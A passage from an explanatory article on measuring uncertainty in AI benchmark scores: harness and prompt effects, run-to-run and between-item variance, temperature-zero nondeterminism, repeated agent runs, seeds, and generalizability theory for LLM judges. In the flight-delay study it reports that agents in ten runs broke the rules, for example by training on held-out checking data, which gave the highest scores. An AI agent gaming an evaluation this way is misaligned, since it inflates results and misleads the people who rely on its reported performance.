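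Harnesses seem to interact with models too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness gained about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses suited particular models. Less complete designs are hard to interpret. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, reports that switching harness changed scores on a coding benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In a comparison of the two models, most of the change would cancel if the same switch moved both scores in the same direction, but the changes would add if it moved them in opposite directions. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) crossed two models with three harnesses and found that pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but it used only 50 tasks, too few to measure an interaction of a few points.

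Messing estimates that the model-by-harness interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, based on 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A lead involves two models, so its standard deviation across harnesses is 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. If one model led another by 5 points on average, it would trail under roughly one harness in six, assuming a normal distribution. The leaderboard's published error margins separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate once Messing allowed for the harness.

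That calculation treats harnesses as another kind of prompt variant, drawn at random from a wider range. This is debatable by Messing's own standard, because a harness can change the available tools and time, and so arguably the task itself. *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving one OpenAI model between two harnesses lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task eliminated the difference. Where a time limit explains the difference, an evaluator would do better to report results at each limit than to average over harnesses.

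The choice of batch also determines what we can conclude from a comparison. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 prompts. They first treated all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, which made almost every model distinguishable from the next. They then computed the difference between two models within each subject and used the spread of the 57 differences to estimate the standard error. In this second analysis, several models could share a rank, with three candidates for fourth place. The average difference between any two models was the same in both analyses, and only its standard error changed.

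When they used prompts as the batches instead, the ranking was again nearly as sharp as in the first analysis, even with only 57 of the 100 prompts. They conclude that the differences between models vary more by subject than by prompt. This is good evidence for MMLU, but the sharp ranking depends on averaging over dozens of prompts. An evaluator who uses one prompt averages out none of the model-by-prompt variation.

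### Variation between items and between runs

Within one condition, the variance of a model's results has a between-item part and a run-to-run part. Let p_i be the model's chance of getting item i right on any one run, and let p̄ be the average of these chances. If s_i is the result of one run, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then

s_i − p̄ = (s_i − p_i) + (p_i − p̄)

Now square both sides and average over runs and items. The cross term vanishes, because s_i − p_i averages to zero over repeated runs of any one item. A result that equals 1 with probability p_i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), so

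total variance = average of (p_i − p̄)² + average of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first term is the between-item variance and the second is the run-to-run variance. For right-or-wrong scores they always add up to p̄(1 − p̄). This is why the consistent and erratic models in the earlier example, which both scored 70%, had the same standard deviation. Each had a total variance of 0.21 per answer, which came entirely from differences between items for the consistent model and between runs for the erratic one.

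Suppose a model answers five items four times each:

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Proportion right | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The overall accuracy is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. The five proportions have a variance of 0.125, and the average variance within an item is also 0.125, so the variation seems to divide equally between and within items.

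This division overstates the differences between items. Each proportion comes from only four runs, so the proportions would differ somewhat even if the model had the same chance on every item. The remedy, as for the sites in the mouse trial, is to subtract the part due to error. With K runs per item, Wang derives

between-item variance ≈ variance of the proportions − (average variance within an item)/(K − 1)

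The subtraction is 0.125/3, or about 0.042. That leaves 0.083 between items and moves the 0.042 to the run-to-run variance, which becomes 0.167. Run-to-run variation is therefore twice as large as the variation between items. (With only five items, one should also divide by four instead of five when computing the variance of the proportions, but with hundreds of items this makes no difference.)

Adding more items does not remove the error, because every item's proportion contains it. Using 500 mathematics problems with five runs each, Wang found that without the correction, the estimated between-item variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

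With one run per item, K − 1 is zero, so no correction is possible. The total variance is still known, but a lucky guess cannot be distinguished from an item that suits the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the same point about the interaction between models and items.

Setting the temperature to zero may make every run identical, but it does not make the score more informative about other items. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false items correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is then 0.083 and the run-to-run variance is 0.167, the same as the corrected figures above. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The run-to-run variance disappears and the between-item variance triples to 0.25.

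### Accuracy on these items or on items like them

How much the between-item variance matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in it.

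For N items with K runs each, the variance of the average score is

benchmark accuracy: (run-to-run variance)/(NK)

generalized accuracy: (between-item variance)/N + (run-to-run variance)/(NK)

The first formula omits the between-item variance because a repeat would use the same items. A hard item lowers the score in every repeat, so it doesn't make repeats differ. A fresh set of items might contain more or fewer hard items, and running the old set more times can't average out that variation. The figures below are for 500 items with the variances from the small matrix.

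| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

With 100 runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about generalized accuracy comes from the choice of items.

An evaluator who treated the 2,000 answers from four runs as independent would get a standard error of 1.1 points, which is wrong for both targets. The items may not be independent either. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as separate items gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62. Translations of a question resemble pups from one litter, so the number of questions is closer to the real N than the number of versions.

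Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model for estimating generalized accuracy. It gives each AI model an underlying capability and each item a difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random effects. Such statistical models usually use the log-odds of a right answer, log[p/(1 − p)], to keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter starts with the simplest version, in which the log-odds equal capability minus difficulty. An AI model with capability 1 then has a 73% chance of answering correctly on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

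Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item results by √N, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but this precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

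The mixed model also showed that two tasks with the same average score can differ in where their variance comes from. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The table questions differed more from one another, but the models' answers to each one were more consistent from run to run. For a single model scoring 83%, the total variance is 0.14 on either task, so more variation between items leaves less between runs. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic task, and extra items more with the table task.

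Generalized accuracy is usually the better target for claims about ability. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the goal is to do well on the benchmark's own items, as in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions. This is similar to the choice between fixed and random sites in the mouse trial.

Another team that repeats an AI evaluation normally uses the same items, so between-item variance is irrelevant to whether that team will get the same score. Messing criticises several benchmarks for publishing error margins that reflect only repeated runs, and advises readers to treat such margins as lower bounds. These margins are too narrow for estimates of generalized accuracy because they leave out the choice of items. They can also be too narrow for predicting another team's score on the same items, because that team may use a different prompt, harness or provider.

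When two models are compared on the same items, the items act like batches, so their general difficulty cancels and only the model-by-item interaction remains. Suppose model A always solves the same 140 of 200 items and model B always solves the same 130. If B's 130 are all among A's 140, A's lead of 5 points has a standard error of about 1.5 points for items like these. If the two sets of solved items are unrelated, the standard error is about 4.7 points and the lead could easily be luck. In both cases, repeated runs would always show a lead of exactly 5 points. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each item, then estimating the standard error from those differences.

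### Where the analogy with biology breaks down

Each mouse in the lifespan trial provided one lifespan on one diet, so the biologists had to compare different mice and rely on random assignment to make the groups alike. An evaluator can give the same item to both models, under every prompt, as often as the budget allows. Wang contrasts this with medicine, where a doctor cannot undo a treatment to try it again on the same patient, and with tests of people, who remember their earlier answers.

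A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier runs, so its answers do not show the drift that worried Gosset in routine duplicates. But runs can still lose their independence if the harness leaves behind files that influence the next attempt, or if the provider updates the model partway through the evaluation.

Even independent runs share the model, the items and the prompt, so they can all give the same misleading result. Wang imagines two models that have each memorised about half of 100 leaked questions, chosen at random, and can answer no others. If one model had seen five more questions than the other, it would lead by 5 points on every run, although neither is better on new questions. The standard error across items would show that the lead could be luck.

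Scores also differ from measurements such as a mouse's lifespan. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is determined by the probability of success, whereas lifespans can vary by any amount around their average. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so an apparent interaction can depend on the scale, as it did for the DNA constructs. If a clearer prompt doubles two models' odds of a right answer, a model at 50% rises to 67% and a model at 90% rises to 95%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, but the difference in log-odds stays the same. This effect is probably too small to explain why o3 Mini gained less from structured prompts. It began at about 71%, and the proportional change in odds that lifts a model from 50% to 56% would have lifted it by nearly 5 points.

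## Repeated runs and random seeds

The easiest way to replicate an AI evaluation result is to run the evaluation again with the same model, prompt, harness and provider. The spread of results across such runs measures repeatability. It predicts another team's results only if that team keeps everything else the same.

### Why identical settings give different results

Above temperature zero, the obvious cause is the random sampling of tokens, and some commercial services give users no way to fix the seed.

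Outputs can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero, even though the model no longer picks tokens at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to how servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because the computer keeps a limited number of digits, that order can change the total. With three digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens when another 4 is added. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

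A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the order in which the software adds numbers depends on how many requests there are. The same group of requests gives exactly the same result every time, but users can't control who else is using the server, so the rounding varies unpredictably from their point of view. Thinking Machines rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations that generate text do not normally depend on that order.

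To measure the effect, the company asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally takes 26. Using a fixed order makes an answer repeatable but no more representative, because it only determines which of the possible answers appears.

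An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, repeatedly asked six models questions about compass directions. No combination of temperature and seed made every model's answers repeatable, but the only model they ran on their own computer always gave the same answers when they fixed the seed. They suggested that this was because it did not use distributed, parallel processing, but the reason may instead be that nobody else was sending it requests.

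Agents add another source of variation because their tools vary in how long they take. A program that usually needs about two minutes, run under a two-minute limit, will finish in time on some runs and not on others. Time limits can also affect repeatability in tests without agents. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted programs written by 16 models to an automatic judge. The judge rejected 7.3% of the programs for exceeding the time limit, and the researchers warn that identical code can pass on one submission and fail on another.

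Small differences matter more for agents because each step depends on the previous ones. In one example from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, an agent had to add a method to a piece of web software. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first planned to "search for" the relevant code and the second planned to "check" it. The first run searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

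Setting the temperature to zero only delays such splits. For one agent in that study, it moved the median position of the first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a record thousands of tokens long.

### Ten runs of the same agent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how much these differences affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The researchers tested three models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

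| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

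Within a configuration, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Using temperature zero instead of the recommended temperature never reduced the standard deviation. Pooled over the six pairs, the variance was almost 50% higher at zero, but with ten runs per configuration, chance could easily produce that difference. Temperature zero clearly lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other.

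With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows how such differences can mislead. Its system has several components and ranks the rare diseases that a patient might have. The researchers removed one component at a time and reran the system on 624 patients. These components act only after the ranking is complete, so they cannot affect it. Yet the share of patients whose actual disease was ranked first changed by up to 2.4 points, because the component that ranks the diseases had sampled new answers. Anyone who did not know this might have concluded that one of the removed components was making the rankings worse.

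The usual formula for the number of runs each agent needs is

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference to detect. The constants correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. These figures apply only to differences on the same 500 tasks.

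More runs in the same harness would not have revealed how much the harness affected the result. At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in nano-agent but by only half a point in R2E-Gym. Ten runs in nano-agent alone would have shown the 32-point lead with a standard error of about half a point. The harnesses differed in several ways, including their limits on tool calls, which were 500 in one and 100 in the other.

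### How much of the variance comes from the runs

DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% in R2E-Gym implies a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226 per task. Over 500 tasks, that gives a standard deviation of √(0.226/500), or 2.1 points. This is how much single-run scores would vary if every run used fresh tasks. On the same 500 tasks, the scores varied by 1.5 points. The ratio of the variances, (1.5/2.1)², suggests that about half the total variance is between runs and the rest is between tasks.

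Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The 95% interval for the 1.5-point estimate is about 1.0 to 2.7 points, so variation between runs could account for anything from a quarter of the variance to all of it. An evaluator planning a study to detect a 2-point difference could need anywhere from 5 to 30 runs per agent. Three runs give a much rougher estimate. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points over three complete runs of GPT-5.4 and describes the variation as small, but the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 7.6 points.

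The results on individual tasks contain much more information than the ten totals. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance between runs on that task is v = p(1 − p). The chance that five attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v)

Averaged over the tasks, DeepSWE-preview had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times. The difference, 37.4%, is the average chance of a mixed result. If attempts are independent, that chance is 5v(1 − v) for each task, where v is the variance of a single pass/fail attempt, so v(1 − v) averages 0.075. Since v can't exceed 0.25, its average must be between 0.075 and 0.100. If the tasks are also independent within a run, the standard deviation between runs is between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and variation between runs accounts for 33% to 44% of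 the total variance. The planned study would then need 6 to 8 runs per agent.

Repeated runs can matter much less when the model writes a single answer. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, variation between runs made up about 26% of the total variation. Unlimited repetition would narrow that model's confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that would benefit most.

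New problems help more, but they cost more to write and check. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per problem that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget:

runs per problem = √[(run-to-run variance × cost of a new problem) / (between-item variance × cost of a run)]

With the median variances, five runs per problem are about right if adding a problem takes as many resources as 90 runs, and one is enough if it takes as many as 4. However, estimating the run-to-run variance requires at least two runs per problem.

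To forecast a repeat by the same team, Blackwell and colleagues recommend a prediction interval based on the spread of the run totals. If n runs have a mean score of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the average of m new runs should fall within

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

where t is 2.26 for ten original runs and 95% confidence. For DeepSWE-preview, one new run should score between 30.8% and 38.0%, and the average of ten new runs should be between 32.9% and 35.9%. The forecast does not cover a change of harness, prompt or provider.

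### When runs vary more than independent tasks allow

The range of 1.2 to 1.4 points assumes that DeepSWE-preview's tasks succeed or fail independently within a run. A disturbance to a whole run, such as a slow server, would make the totals vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. DeepSWE-preview's observed 1.5 points is only slightly above the range. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed figure was 1.1. Neither result suggests such a disturbance, though ten totals would reveal only a large one.

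Zhou and colleagues found that the average pass rates of their five runs differed by at most 0.8 points under one prompt and 1.4 under the other, no more than chance would explain. But they had submitted the five requests for each problem together, and the provider could process them in any order, so the comparison could not detect gradual drift. It would also miss a provider that stored its first answer and returned it five times, which would look like perfect consistency. The researchers recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately mixing the order.

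Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), address a different kind of overdispersion. They start from the model described earlier, in which an agent's capability and an item's difficulty determine the agent's probability p of solving it. Under this model, the number of successes in n runs would follow a binomial distribution, but the actual counts are often more extreme. An agent may solve one item every time and fail another every time, even though the model gives it a 50% chance on each.

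The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each combination of agent and item its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution centred on p. A parameter called κ controls how closely these probabilities cluster around p. The variance of the number of successes becomes

n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)/(κ + 1)]

When κ is very large, the bracket is close to 1 and the model is nearly binomial. Suppose p is 0.5 and the agent makes four attempts. The binomial model gives a 12.5% chance that all four have the same outcome, and the beta-binomial model with κ = 1 gives 55%. When κ = 1, the correlation between two attempts at the same item is 1/(κ + 1), or 0.5, and four attempts contain as much information about p as 1.6 independent ones. With a single attempt, the two models are identical.

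This excess does not make the total score vary more from run to run. The model that always solved the same 140 items scored 70% every time. A slow server, by contrast, makes the total vary between runs even when the items stay the same. A good beta-binomial fit is therefore not evidence that another run would give a very different score.

Buran and Čadek fitted the model to results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The model fitted both sets of results much better than the binomial version did. The rankings of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. The two models can therefore give nearly the same ranking even when the evidence that adjacent agents differ is much weaker than it appears.

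The two researchers also contributed to *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a larger test in which ten models searched for 95 known security flaws, four times each, with and without background information about the code. In 62% of cases where a model found a flaw, it missed the same flaw on at least one of its four attempts. The beta-binomial model still predicted the results far better than the binomial one, because successes clustered on particular combinations of model and flaw. In the paper's equations, a small κ means that attempts agree more than independent coin tosses would, although Simecek and colleagues describe it as meaning that they agree less.

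Ignoring this correlation can make intervals far too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated verdicts from language models to estimate how often the models accept wrong answers. The binomial interval, which ignores the correlation, contained the rate calculated from human labels in none of 42 settings. The beta-binomial interval, which allows for it, contained that rate in 90% of settings on one set of questions but only 57% on a harder set.

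### Fifty-two runs of one job

A company that uses an agent for its own work may care about one job rather than an average over hundreds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether US flights will leave late and let them run 40 experiments to improve it. The program learned from 2005 flights, and the agents could check their changes on 2006 flights. The researchers scored the finished programs on a million 2006 flights that no agent had seen. The score is the chance that a program ranks a late flight as more likely to be late than a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

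They paired three harnesses with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. This comparison makes the pairings look more different than they were, because it sets a standard deviation against a full range. The published averages imply that the choice of pairing accounts for only about 9% of the variance in single runs. Little of the rest came from the scoring, since retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

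Comparisons based on few runs were therefore unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from two harnesses on the same model, the weaker harness came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest difference between two harnesses on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

These figures exclude ten of the 312 runs because the agents in those ten broke the rules, for example by training on the 2006 flights meant only for checking. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding all ten reduced the median standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. But the researchers checked every run against the same rules and published the figures with and without the ten runs, and the gap between the best and worst pairings hardly changed.

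They then tested the programs on a million flights from 2007. Across 446 runs that followed the rules, including some with a larger model, the average gain over the starting program fell by about two thirds, from 0.0280 to 0.0092. The starting program did slightly better on the 2007 flights, so they were not harder in general. None of the 446 programs had scored below the starting program on the 2006 flights, but 33 did on the 2007 flights.

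No number of repeats on the 2006 flights would have revealed the drop in 2007. With 446 runs, the average gain for 2006 has a margin of error of only about 0.001, but the gain fell by almost 0.019 in 2007. Every agent had tuned its program to 2006, so all the runs shared that year as a condition, just as a laboratory's replicates share a building and equipment. The spread between runs in 2006 was also a poor guide to the spread in 2007, which was lower, at 0.0060. A single later year shows that the gain can shrink, but estimating how much it varies from year to year would require data from several more.

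### Training seeds and checkpoints

Testing a claim about a training method calls for repeated training with new seeds, which change the model's random starting values and often the order of the training data. Dodge and colleagues (2020), cited by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, fine-tuned one existing model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and the results differed substantially.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, measured how much benchmark scores vary between models trained from different starting values. For models with around 7 billion parameters, having the model complete a text instead of choosing from a list of answers often reduced the variance. More elaborate methods from human testing, such as modelling each item's difficulty, did little to reduce it. The noise in a comparison of training methods therefore depends partly on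 the benchmark's question format.

New seeds do not vary everything that another team might do differently. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much to adjust the model at each training step. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, Bouthillier and colleagues found in 2021 that hyperparameter choices, data sampling and starting values all contribute variance that can change which method wins a comparison. If a researcher tunes the hyperparameters once and then trains with ten seeds, all ten results share any luck in the tuning. Suppose tuning contributes half the variance of a single result. By the formula for correlated replicates, the standard error estimated from the ten seeds would be about 0.22 times the standard deviation of a single result, but the true standard error would be about 0.74 times that standard deviation. The researcher would have to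 repeat the tuning for each seed to include this variation in the spread.

Few developers can afford to train a large model ten times, but developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. According to *MARO* (2026), Heineman and colleagues (2025) measure a benchmark's noise by how much scores vary between checkpoints. They compare this noise with the benchmark's signal, its ability to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Benchmarks with higher signal-to-noise ratios led to more reliable decisions in small-scale experiments. A developer can therefore use checkpoints to choose a benchmark before paying for a full training run.

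Checkpoints from one training run are less independent than models trained from different seeds, because they share starting values and hyperparameters and each continues from the one before. Their spread can therefore miss most of the variation between seeds. It can also be too large if the model is still improving. Scores of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 at five successive checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, all of it from the steady improvement. Subtracting the trend, or using only checkpoints from after the scores have levelled off, avoids counting this improvement as noise.

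## Prompt wordings and automated judges as sampled conditions

An evaluator who repeats runs with only one prompt or one language model as judge cannot tell how the score would change with a different one. Using several prompts and several judges makes it possible to measure both effects, just as biologists use several days or sites, but the evaluator must then separate several sources of variation at once. Educational researchers have long faced this problem, because an exam mark depends on the questions, the examiner and the day.

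### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus an error, and defines reliability as the share of score variance that comes from the true values. In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which divides the error by source. Under their approach, generalizability theory, a test's reliability depends on which sources of error are considered. For example, its scores may agree closely between days but much less between examiners.

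The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, which is whatever the scores should tell apart, such as students, essays or AI models. The researcher also decides which conditions are acceptable, meaning that a score from any of them would serve equally well. A generalizability study then measures the objects under a sample of these conditions and estimates a variance component for each source of variation and each interaction. A decision study uses those components to calculate how precise another design would be. The forecast for a fourth site in the mouse trial was this kind of calculation, with site as the only source.

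Suppose that judge models rate a set of written responses. If each response's rating is an average over n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_k runs of each combination, then

relative error variance = V_rp/n_p + V_rj/n_j + V_rpj/(n_p n_j) + V_run/(n_p n_j n_k)

V_rp is the response-by-prompt interaction, which is large when a new prompt raises the ratings of some responses and lowers those of others. V_rj is the same for judges, and V_rpj covers disagreements specific to one combination of prompt and judge. V_run is the run-to-run variance. A judge who marks every response half a point lower does not appear in the formula, because the order of the responses stays the same. Such a judge does matter when the level of the score matters, as with a pass mark:

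absolute error variance = relative error variance + V_p/n_p + V_j/n_j + V_pj/(n_p n_j)

The three added terms are general differences in severity between prompts, between judges, and between combinations of the two. If V_r is the variance between the responses themselves, then

generalizability coefficient = V_r / (V_r + relative error variance)

The dependability coefficient has the same form but uses the absolute error variance. Both run from 0 to 1.

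*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essays by 30 writers, scored by two human raters and seven AI raters. It treats the raters and writing tasks as samples from larger sets, but the two task types as fixed.

### A worked example with simulated ratings

Kishore's tutorial uses simulated data. Kishore generated all the ratings from variances chosen in advance, so the example shows how the method works but gives no evidence about real judges. In the example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time, and raters score how appropriate the request is from 0 to 5. Three judge models use four wordings of the same marking scheme, with five runs of each combination, which gives 7,200 ratings. The generalizability study gives these components:

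| Source | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|
| Responses | 1.089 |
| Prompts (general severity) | 0.053 |
| Judges (general severity) | 0.077 |
| Response by prompt | 0.052 |
| Response by judge | 0.154 |
| Prompt by judge | 0.009 |
| Response by prompt by judge | 0.072 |
| Runs and unexplained error | 0.108 |

Many researchers check only whether one judge with one prompt gives the same ratings on every run. The simulated judges do very well on that check, with a median agreement between runs of 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the generalizability coefficient for one prompt, one judge and one run is only 0.74.

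Both figures follow from the table. The relevant total is the variance between responses plus the four terms of the relative error, 1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 1.475. If the prompt and judge never change, their interactions with the responses repeat on every run. A judge who overrates one particular request overrates it all five times. The run-to-run check therefore counts those interactions as signal:

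(1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072) / 1.475 = 0.93

For another researcher with a different prompt and judge, only the first component carries over:

1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74

The decision study then compares designs.

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Ratings per response | Generalizability coefficient | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
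| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Five runs raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, and unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80. Four ratings, from two judges on each of two prompts, raise it to 0.88. Kishore concludes that spreading ratings across both prompts and judges helps most, but in this example nearly all the benefit comes from the judges, since by the same formula one prompt with four judges would reach 0.89.

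A coefficient of 0.74 is higher than that of one simulated human rater (0.69) but lower than that of the average of three (0.87).

With three judges and four prompts, some of the components are as uncertain as the variation between three mouse sites was. The component for the judges' general severity is estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for the response-by-judge interaction is much narrower, from 0.126 to 0.191, because 120 responses contribute to it. But that interval assumes that every judge disagrees with the others to the same extent, which is true here because Kishore built it into the simulation. With real judges, a fourth might disagree far more than the first three, and having those three score more responses would not reveal this.

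### Real judges and real prompts

Messing ran this kind of analysis on real evaluations. In Kishore's example, differences between responses are the signal, but Messing wants the average score over all the items, so differences between items are a source of error, as they were for generalized accuracy.

The first evaluation is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Messing took four AI models' responses to 36 of its prompts, 141 usable responses in all, and had three judge models decide whether each was safe. Each judge used five wordings of its instructions, three temperatures and eight runs. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", and most of the disagreement was over a few borderline responses.

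General differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, differences between items within a hazard category 20.8%, and disagreements between judges about particular responses 16.7%. The general effect of the prompt wording accounted for under 0.5%, but the prompt-by-judge interaction accounted for 12.4%. Changing the wording moved different judges' scores in different directions, and these shifts mostly cancelled out.

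When Messing removed each judge in turn, the judge-related terms still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, so no single judge was responsible for their large share. Using three prompts and three judges, with one run each, would roughly halve the standard error of a design with one prompt and one judge, at nine times the cost. The full design would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

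The 43.8% matters most for an absolute grade, such as one used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If the same judges mark two models, a strict judge lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels when the models are compared. Judges can still distort the comparison if some of them favour particular models, and Messing's analysis has no term for that interaction.

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing tested three models on 200 questions, and differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score. The prompt-related share of 2.7%, given earlier, depends on the number of questions. At around 85% accuracy, the choice of 200 questions gives a model's score a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than the 1.4-point gap between the best and worst of the four prompts. With all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the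 standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the choice of prompt would matter more than the choice of questions.

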